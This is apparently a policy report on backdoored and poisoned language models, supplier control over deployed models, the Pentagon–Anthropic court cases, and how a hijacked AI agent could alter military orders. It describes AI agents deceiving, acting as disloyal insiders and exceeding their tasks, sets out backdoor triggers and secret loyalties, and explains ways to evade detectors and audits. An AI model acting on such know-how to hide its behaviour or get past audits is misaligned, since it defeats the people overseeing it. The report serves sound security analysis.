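The team acknowledges that the experiment did not demonstrate a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the post-training that commercial models go through. They left for future work the behaviours a government would fear most, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular setting.

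Training a model to produce gibberish when it sees a particular phrase could let an attacker disable a ministry's assistant at a moment of his choosing. This is simpler than a secret loyalty, which would require the model to identify who benefits, judge new situations and hide what it is doing, rather than give one learned response to one phrase.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared how hard it is to train a simple backdoor and a secret loyalty into a model with 7 billion parameters. The backdoor was a fixed sentence that made the model declare its love for a certain politician, and it worked every time after 896 training examples. Teaching the same model to favour that politician's interests in varied conversations took a training file of about 60,000 examples, and the model then did so in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed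 to.

Banerjee and Aarne take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. They calculate that if the developer of a model with 5 trillion parameters filtered out 99.9% of the poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant about 250,000 for 250 to get through. They stress that this is still a tiny share of the training text, which is true, but it is also a lot of documents to publish without anyone noticing a pattern. An intelligence service could probably do it, but one person acting alone would struggle. The calculation also extrapolates from a result at 13 billion parameters to a model almost 400 times larger.

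Some newer techniques are very hard to catch by filtering the training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe "inductive" backdoors, which a model learns by generalising from its training data, so neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in that data.

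### Sleeper Agents and what came after

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made backdoors in language models a widely discussed safety problem. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts, they trained models to be helpful unless a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the system prompt. The backdoors survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. The researchers had planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study showed that safety training is a poor way to remove backdoors, not that models develop them by themselves.

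Researchers later built probes, simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity, that could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts their accuracy above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing, and they worked without information about the trigger. The paper also describes a specialised form of training that removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training did. But these results came from laboratory models that nobody had designed to evade probes, and Lamerton and Roger regard it as an open question whether probes would catch a model designed to evade them.

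Detecting a trigger's effect inside a model also does not guarantee a way to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to separate prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Only some of the features that revealed the trigger also controlled the behaviour, and suppressing those could stop it.

Attacks have also advanced. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that works normally until the date in its system prompt falls in 2026. From then on, it still does what the user asks but also sends login credentials to the attacker. This is much closer to what a spy would want than gibberish, and nobody has to deliver the trigger because the date changes on its own.

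### What TrojAI achieved

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI on backdoors in AI models. It announced the programme in 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and government and university laboratories tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of finding a backdoor in a finished model.

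The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean ones for comparison, but it is much less effective on large, complex models. The second, trigger inversion, runs the model and works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that causes it. It takes much more computing, but it was arguably the programme's most successful approach, particularly as the models grew.

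The report's executive summary gives no detection rates, but figures that Khilar cites from other research support the same conclusion. One weight-reading method scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. Trigger inversion has also worked poorly on language models. In a public contest, it recovered about 16% of the triggers in one family of models, roughly what the organisers got by trying random sentences.

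TrojAI's teams also found that models develop exploitable weaknesses without an attacker. For example, an image model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. A government that finds such a weakness cannot easily tell whether anyone put it there. Even after finding a backdoor, the teams could not reliably remove it without harming the model or leaving some of the weakness behind.

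Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". TrojAI could not start work on them until Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, well into the programme. Such models accept an almost unlimited range of inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

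### The scanners of 2026

Microsoft published a more hopeful result a few weeks later. Its scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. When the researchers fed a backdoored model the special markers that normally frame a conversation, it tended to reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, often including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests which ones draw an unusual amount of the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

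That is a strong result, but it applies only to models with up to 14 billion parameters and mostly to backdoors that produce a fixed response. When the planted behaviour was to write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a ministry that can reach a model only through a supplier's service could not use it.

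*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of whether backdoored models leak the data used to poison them. The trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor. The test covered only this leakage, not Microsoft's whole scanner, but it suggests that models leak far less of this data when the trigger is defined by meaning.

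The widest test so far is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave the defender the weights and a description of the behaviour to look for, but no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three automated search methods never found the planted trigger, only phrases that got around the model's safeguards in general. A simpler method, trying about 24,000 candidate words, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. But the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates, which a real defender could do only by luck. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor.

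Khilar's method for detecting backdoors examines only weights, and it correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 small models. The inspector needs a trusted copy of the model from before the suspect training, plus a few clean variants. Khilar then trained eight models as an attacker would, keeping the statistic that reveals a backdoor low. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors worked as well as before.

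Theory suggests that defenders cannot always find a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. The proofs cover certain simpler kinds of network and image models, and most rest on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. They do not cover an attacker who can only add poisoned data to someone else's training set, and one theorist has argued that backdoors planted that way can be reconstructed from the weights. If this holds for language models, a government has a better chance of detecting a backdoor planted by an outsider who poisoned web data than one planted by the supplier who built the model.

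### Searching for a rare signal

A government without a scanner can test the model on many prompts and hope that one sets off the backdoor. The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts also applies here. Suppose the signal occurs in one of every million prompts, and the testers try 100,000 prompts at random. The chance that at least one contains the signal is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The testers would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance.

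Users would come across the same signal quickly. If each of GenAI.mil's two million weekly users typed one prompt, the signal would appear about twice.

An attacker who wants to control when a backdoor activates would choose a far rarer trigger. Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, tokens being the words and word fragments that a model reads. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, so random testing has almost no chance of finding the phrase. The attacker can deliver it in a letter or an intercepted message, as in prompt injection, but the text need not look like an instruction. *SilentCall* also mentions earlier work that tied backdoors to news headlines from after the model's training ended, which no test written before the event could include.

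Microsoft found that backdoors usually also respond to incomplete or garbled versions of the trigger, and in some models a single token is enough, which helps defenders. If such variants made working triggers ten times as common, the 100,000 prompts would have a 63% chance of including one. The testers would still have to recognise the misbehaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but hard if it gives a troop estimate that is 20% too low.

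*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that poisoning can make a model misbehave without a trigger. Searching for a trigger can't reveal this kind of poisoning, so an inspector has to examine the model's output.

### Auditing for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with what they call a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen, up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts such as sabotage or political violence, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations that met these conditions and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

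The researchers then audited the models through conversation alone, using five standard techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it. An auditor who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty found nothing with any technique on any model. Telling the auditor which circumstances set off the loyalty made no difference. The techniques started to work only when the auditor knew whose interests the model served, and the best result was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. An automated auditing agent did little better. Each technique got only 30 responses per model, but the zeros were consistent.

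Checking the training data worked better. A second AI model rated 100 random conversations from each training set for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. This is useful because a single suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. But the share of poison was thousands of times larger than in the 250-document experiment, where a random sample of 100 training documents would almost certainly have contained none. Buyers also rarely get to see the training data.

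The loyalty was unreliable. Even when the automated auditor ran the conversations knowing the politician and the conditions, the three main models showed it in only 40% to 50% of attempts. Models trained with a smaller share of poisoned data almost never did. The researchers think an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. They did not inspect the models' weights or internal activity, which might have revealed what the conversations missed.

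### Was DeepSeek R1 poisoned in the wild?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks of this kind are already happening outside the laboratory. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher, reportedly placed text in public code repositories that ended up in R1's training data and let users get around its safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne cite only a write-up that Pliny co-authored.

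The claim is true only if R1 trained on the text and learned the weakness from it. If the model had access to web search, it may instead have found the text while answering, which would be prompt injection and would not change the weights. R1's safeguards may also have been easy to bypass even without the text. ToxScreen's search methods kept finding phrases that unlocked a model but were not the planted trigger, so a phrase that works is weak evidence that somebody planted it. DeepSeek could settle the matter by searching its training data or by training a copy without the text.

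The claim is plausible, since one person could easily produce 250 documents, but it remains unproven. If true, it would show that an outsider weakened a commercial model's refusals through public text, but not that the model acted on anyone's behalf.

### Could today's models sustain a secret loyalty?

Banerjee and Aarne concede that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, though they expect this to change soon. Their assessment of current models' abilities already looks out of date. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which models pursued a goal through several deceptive steps, and others in which they acted like disloyal insiders in a simulated company. In one of its own cases, an agent wrecked its owner's email system while protecting a secret for someone else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer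 of 2026 also carried out a complicated operation that nobody had asked for.

The agents in these cases had picked up a goal from their situation or their task. Nobody had planted a lasting loyalty to a chosen party in them, and several behaved too erratically to be very useful as spies. A sophisticated secret loyalty would have to hold across thousands of unrelated tasks, survive later training and stay hidden from people looking for it. In the closest public experiment, by Lamerton and Roger, the model's loyalty often failed to appear in unfamiliar conversations.

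Banerjee and Aarne argue that the same poisoning method might produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending mostly on how capable the model is. If so, a technique that produces a crude bias today could give a more capable later model a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's results count somewhat against this, because their loyalty needed far more training data than a backdoor did, at least in models well below the current frontier. An attacker who needs tens of thousands of carefully written examples is unlikely to get them into the training data by posting text on the web. He would need access to post-training, which the supplier's own staff already have.

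## Can the supplier change or disable a model from a distance?

A supplier can change or shut down a model on its own servers at any time. It loses most of that power over a copy it hands to someone else, and it has no direct access to a copy on an isolated network. But the copy still contains anything the supplier built into the model beforehand. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in two American courts over how much this should worry a government. Each side won in one court, and neither court settled the technical question.

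### Three places to keep a model

Besides its weights and system prompt, a model in use usually has filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and can block them. Who controls the weights, prompt and filters depends mostly on whose computers they run on.

If a ministry uses a model on the supplier's servers, every question goes to the supplier. The supplier can close the account. It can also replace the weights overnight, rewrite its part of the system prompt or tighten a filter, and the ministry may notice only that the answers have changed.

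A government cloud is a set of data centres reserved for government work, usually run by a large cloud company. The developer's power over a model running there depends on how new versions are installed. If installation is automatic, the developer has almost as much power as it would if the model ran on its own servers. If the government tests each version and decides when to switch, the developer can influence only what is in the new version. The cloud company's administrators also have power over the model, because they run the machines.

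On an isolated network, the model is a file that someone has carried in. The developer can refuse to supply a newer version but cannot access the copy already there.

| Where the model runs | Who can change the weights | Who can change the system prompt and filters | Who can cut off service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's servers | The supplier, at any time | The supplier; the ministry can usually add instructions of its own | The supplier, at once |
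| Government cloud with updates | The developer, through a new version; possibly the cloud company's administrators | Whoever runs the software around the model, which depends on the contract | The cloud company or the government; the developer too, if the software depends on its servers |
| Fixed copy on an isolated network | Only people with access to the machines | The government or its contractor | Only people with access to the machines |

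Versions of the same product can have very different controls. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two versions of Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that scores each prompt for risk. This monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

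In 2025 a supplier's ordinary settings interfered with work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests malice.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

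Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to alter a hosted model, because it requires no training and affects every user at once. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had edited the bot's prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy and bypassed the normal review of prompt edits.

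xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

If that account is accurate, this was a hijacking by someone with technical access but no authority. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so out of place and Grok was posting them in public. An instruction to play down one country's troop movements would have been much harder to spot, particularly in a ministry's private assistant.

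Grok is now also on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon's version may well have its own system prompt and stricter controls, so the incident does not show that an xAI employee could change what Grok tells officers there. But it is a good reason for the Pentagon to know exactly who could make such a change.

### Engineers in China on the Pentagon's cloud

People who had no part in building a model may be able to tamper with it when it runs in a government cloud. Microsoft's "digital escorts", the Americans who supervised engineers in China, worked on the servers and software that such a model would depend on. According to ProPublica, an engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on a repair, and an escort in the United States picked it up. On a video call, the engineer sent commands and the escort entered them into the federal cloud.

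Microsoft created this arrangement because the Defense Department lets only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents handle its most sensitive data. It had been running for nearly a decade and covered the most sensitive information below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, told ProPublica that he probably should have known about it.

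Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that if a script had a harmless name but did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". He also said the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it reviewed requests internally. Nobody has shown that an engineer used the arrangement for an attack. Within days of the article, Microsoft announced that its engineers in China would no longer work on the Pentagon's cloud.

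ProPublica was writing about cloud maintenance in general, not AI, but a model in the cloud is also a set of files on servers that somebody maintains. Anyone whose commands run on those servers with enough privileges could edit the system prompt, replace the weights or stop the service without help from the model's developer.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and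 that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

For the Pentagon, the issue was who decides. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He had a serious point, whatever one thinks of his tone. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, so a supplier's veto over operations would weaken civilian control. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department and not to private companies. But he thought a supplier could decline to sell its product for a use it considered unsafe, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. (Whether a model should itself refuse an unlawful order is a separate question.)

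On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government typically reserves the label for firms from adversary countries, such as Huawei, according to an AFP report in Dawn.

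Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the formal justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. In a later declaration he said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to depart from one of its limits. No one disputes that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

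According to the Associated Press (2026), Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on classified military networks.

Two Anthropic executives told the California court that the company delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and that the model does not change after that. They said Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot send a small update, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before the Pentagon uses it.

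### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favour. By then the government had stopped arguing that the company could interfere with a deployed model. Its lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic as their remaining argument.

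The designation Lin reviewed rested on section 3252, a procurement law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that the law targets covert acts, and that a company openly insisting on its contract terms does not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting.

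The government's conduct weakened its case. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier.

Lin also faulted the government for not explaining why its own testing would miss a planted vulnerability. Research on backdoors provides some support for the government here. Testers who don't know the trigger seldom find a backdoor, and isolating the network doesn't prevent the backdoor from activating. A supplier may therefore be able to influence a model it cannot reach, in ways it planned in advance.

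But this is equally true of Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models the Pentagon uses, and there is no evidence that Anthropic planted anything. Lin noted that many defence IT suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The danger justifies checking every supplier's models rather than singling out the one that argued in public.

### The appeals court ruling

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to that designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the Pentagon's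 supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, largely because of how it read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law. The law covers risks from any person, not only from an adversary. It lists sabotage, the malicious addition of unwanted functions and the extraction of data, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, the supplier's motive is irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply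 Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". But Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority considered that manipulation.

According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

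This is a stronger argument than the one about remote shutdown because it doesn't depend on a secret connection. A model trained to refuse a task will also refuse it on an isolated network. The argument is consistent with the California record, in which the limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic cannot enforce its limits on a model it has already delivered, but it could train its next model to follow them.

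The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. Lin had concluded the opposite about the actions before her.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "otherwise manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covered only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

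A commentary in the National Law Review shows how far that reading could extend. A company that can cut off a hosted service when the customer doesn't pay could "deny" the government access, and one that can push updates could "manipulate" the product. The reading describes suppliers' technical power accurately, but it covers nearly all of them, so it gives the government little help in deciding which to exclude.

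Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. The request was still pending on 18 November, when the administration urged the full court to refuse it, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says such petitions are unlikely to succeed, but that this one is more promising than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

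Meanwhile both rulings stand. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the California court has permanently blocked the designation under section 3252. But the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill in Congress that would prohibit designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

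### What the courts left open

Neither court decided whether a supplier can control a deployed model from a distance. Lin accepted Anthropic's account, which came from the company's own executives, because the government offered no evidence against it. In Washington the government abandoned the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. The judges did not have to decide whether the Pentagon's tests would catch a poisoned update.

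Anthropic's account is plausible, because a file of weights has no link to its maker unless the surrounding software provides one. But the account covers only one company's product under particular contracts. It does not apply to a model on a supplier's own servers, and it does not establish what a cloud company's administrators could do. A government could check whether its own systems can be changed or disabled remotely by having independent engineers list every outside connection and every account that can change the files.

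### The cost of a copy that nobody updates

A government that distrusts its supplier could keep a fixed copy of a model and refuse all replacements. Nobody could then secretly install a poisoned version, but the copy would keep every weakness it had when it arrived. In Anthropic's own tests of prompt injection, attackers were nearly three times as likely to succeed against Claude Opus 4.8 as against its successor, Opus 5. A ministry that kept the older model would have kept the higher risk. The gap would probably widen, because attackers could practise on public copies of the same model and reuse whatever worked for as long as the ministry kept it.

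A supplier can repair a hosted service much faster. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. However, the access that lets a supplier repair every customer's system would also let a disloyal employee, or a spy with an employee's password, corrupt every one of those systems.

Staff can repair the ordinary software around a model, such as its filters and tools, without changing the weights. Replacing the weights is a bigger step. The new model may resist attacks better, but it may also behave differently in tasks that officials rely on, so the government has to test it from the beginning. Known weaknesses stay open during testing, but rushing the tests makes it more likely that a poisoned version will get through. Better checks on updates would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

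A political quarrel can also leave a government with an outdated model. After the Pentagon banned Anthropic and declared it a security risk, Anthropic was still the only company that could supply a repaired version of any copy of Claude still on the Pentagon's networks. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month phase-out. Amodei had already offered to help, but a government that buys its models from a foreign company could not count on such an offer and would find it harder to carry out such a threat.

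## Could a hijacked AI system move troops or fire weapons?

A hijacked AI system could not easily send American or German troops abroad with a false order, because several offices handle each deployment and some of them would notice that nobody had asked for it. It could more easily change a genuine order before someone approves it. Uncrewed weapons are a more serious worry, since only a few people, or none, may see a command before the weapon carries it out. There is no public case of anyone using a hijacked language model to move a military unit or fire a weapon, so any estimate of the risk depends on how orders are transmitted and on the security of the software that handles them.

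### How an American unit gets its orders

Suppose the general who commands American forces in Europe wants another battalion near a tense border. He cannot simply take one from a base in Texas. Federal law lets only the defense secretary transfer forces from one major command to another, under procedures that the president has approved. In outline, the general's request goes through six steps:

1. Request: his staff write down what kind of unit they need, for what task and for how long. They send this to the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
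2. Planning: the Joint Staff weigh the request against other needs, and the Army proposes a particular battalion. Planners work out dates, equipment and transport.
3. Review: military and civilian lawyers check the legal basis, and policy officials consider how allies and opponents will react.
4. Approval: the chairman gives his advice, and the secretary approves or refuses the order. The president can also take the decision himself.
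5. Transmission: the Joint Staff send the approved order to the commands concerned over classified message systems.
6. Execution: each headquarters on the way down writes its own, more detailed order, until the battalion commander tells his soldiers when to assemble. Another command supplies the aircraft and ships.

A language model could help with the paperwork at every step. It could turn the general's wishes into a formal request, compare candidate battalions, summarise the legal arguments or write the secretary's one-page briefing. The agents on GenAI.mil already draft staff estimates, though in April they had clearance only for unclassified work, and deployment orders are usually classified. In March 2025 the Pentagon began a project with Scale AI, called Thunderforge, to bring AI agents into planning at the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

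Orders are authenticated at the fifth step, and again whenever a headquarters passes them on, mostly with encryption and digital credentials. These protect an order once it exists, but they don't show how its wording was chosen.

Many troop movements do not need the whole procedure. A general can usually move troops he already has in the region under his existing authority, so a battalion in Poland could go to the border without a new decision by the secretary. A hijacker would have to deceive fewer offices to cause such a move.

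### Following a forged order

Suppose a hijacker controls an AI agent that the Joint Staff uses to draft documents. He wants the Texas battalion moved to the border so that the government on the other side will expect an attack.

If the hijacker forges the general's request, the Joint Staff will discuss it with the general's staff, who have never heard of it. He would have to control those conversations too, or deceive the general into wanting the troops. During planning, he would also have to satisfy the battalion's division, which knows whether the unit is ready, and transport planners, who need accurate lists of vehicles and cargo. Lawyers and policy officials would ask what the mission is for, and they can ask people whose answers the hijacked agent does not write.

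He could skip all of this and forge a finished order. He would need access to the classified network, the credentials of an office authorized to send such orders, and a matching entry in the record of the secretary's approvals. The general in Europe would also have to receive a copy without asking why he was getting a battalion he had not requested.

A battalion commander who believed the order still could not deploy his troops alone. He needs aircraft, fuel and ammunition from organisations with their own records, and foreign governments have to let the aircraft through. In an emergency, people would have less time to check the order with each other. The Army's rapid-response force, for example, trains to send its first troops within 18 hours of being ordered to go.

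Altering a genuine order is more practical. Suppose the general did ask for the battalion, and the draft puts its assembly area 40 kilometres from the border. The hijacked agent changes this to 4 kilometres. If the reviewers miss the change, the secretary approves the altered order, and every headquarters correctly authenticates it because it has formal approval.

How likely the reviewers are to miss the change depends on whether they check separately. Suppose, for illustration, that five offices examine the order and each has a one-in-five chance of missing the change. If they work independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). If they all read the same AI-written summary, which gives the distance as 40 kilometres, they could all make the same mistake, and the chance is closer to one in five. Using one AI system for the request, the plan, the legal summary and the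 briefing would therefore remove much of the protection that comes from involving so many people.

### Germany's parliamentary vote

An American deployment usually needs no prior vote in Congress. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed missions abroad need the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Under a 2005 law, the government submits a request that states the mission's purpose, legal basis, area, duration, cost and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot change it. It can later end the mission by withdrawing its approval.

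A hijacker who wanted to send a German battalion abroad would have to fake a public parliamentary process. The request for a mandate is printed as a parliamentary paper, members debate it, and newspapers report the result. A German officer can therefore check whether a mission has a mandate without relying on any military computer. An American battalion commander has no equivalent public record to check for most deployments.

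The rule has exceptions, however. For minor missions, approval is assumed unless enough members demand a debate within seven days. When delay would be dangerous, the government may act first and seek approval afterwards. In 2011 German military aircraft evacuated civilians from Libya without a vote, and the court later held that the government did not need to seek approval for an operation that was already over. Routine stationing of troops in an allied country, such as the German brigade in Lithuania, doesn't need approval either. A forged order would be most believable if it appeared to fall under one of these exceptions.

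A vote in the Bundestag would not protect Germany from false intelligence, because members depend largely on the government for secret information about a crisis.

### The Captain of Köpenick

Soldiers obeyed false orders long before armies had computers. On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker who had spent much of his life in prison, put on a second-hand captain's uniform, stopped some soldiers in Berlin and told them he was acting on the Kaiser's orders. About ten men followed him by train to Köpenick, where they occupied the town hall and arrested the mayor and the treasurer. Voigt took more than 3,500 marks from the town's funds, sent his prisoners to Berlin under guard and disappeared. The police caught him ten days later.

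According to the usual account, the mayor asked to see a warrant, and Voigt replied that the soldiers were his warrant. The soldiers had checked only his uniform, but by obeying him they made him credible to everyone else. A forged order could gain credibility in a similar way. If one headquarters accepts it and writes its own order to carry it out, the next headquarters receives a message with genuine credentials.

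Voigt's success was small for reasons that still matter. He could be in only one place, and a captain's uniform let him take over a few soldiers but not a regiment, whose colonel would have expected orders from his own superiors. The deception also failed within hours, when the prisoners reached Berlin and the officers there knew of no such order. An impostor who worked through a widely used AI system could reach many offices at once. A superior who knew he had given no such order could still expose the deception, unless the system acted before anyone asked him.

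### Weapons with fewer people in between

Uncrewed weapons reduce the number of people an attacker has to deceive, but the size of the reduction varies greatly with the type of system. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* distinguishes drones that a person flies remotely, systems that recommend targets to a person, and autonomous weapons, which, once activated by a person, can select and attack a target without further human involvement.

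Today's drones often need several people to operate them. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that in Ukraine a single drone flown by a pilot through its camera usually needs three to six. Besides the pilot, someone watches the sensors, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander decides whether to attack. Because this work is slow and expensive, the researchers want software to take over much of it. But each of these people could also notice that a target makes no sense.

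The table shows what would happen to a false order to fire under several arrangements if the hijacker already controlled the software that passes orders to the weapons.

| Weapon | Who acts between the order and the effect | What else the hijacker would have to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Howitzer | Officers who approve the target; the gun crew | The officers' knowledge of where their own troops and civilians are |
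| Remotely piloted drone | Pilot, sensor operator, engineer, commander | Their view of the target through the camera |
| Drone that finds a target in a chosen area | Whoever prepares it, chooses the area and launches it | Checks before launch; limits on area and time; a recall signal, if the drone can receive one |
| Many armed drones under one program | A few supervisors | The supervisors' attention; limits stored separately in each drone |

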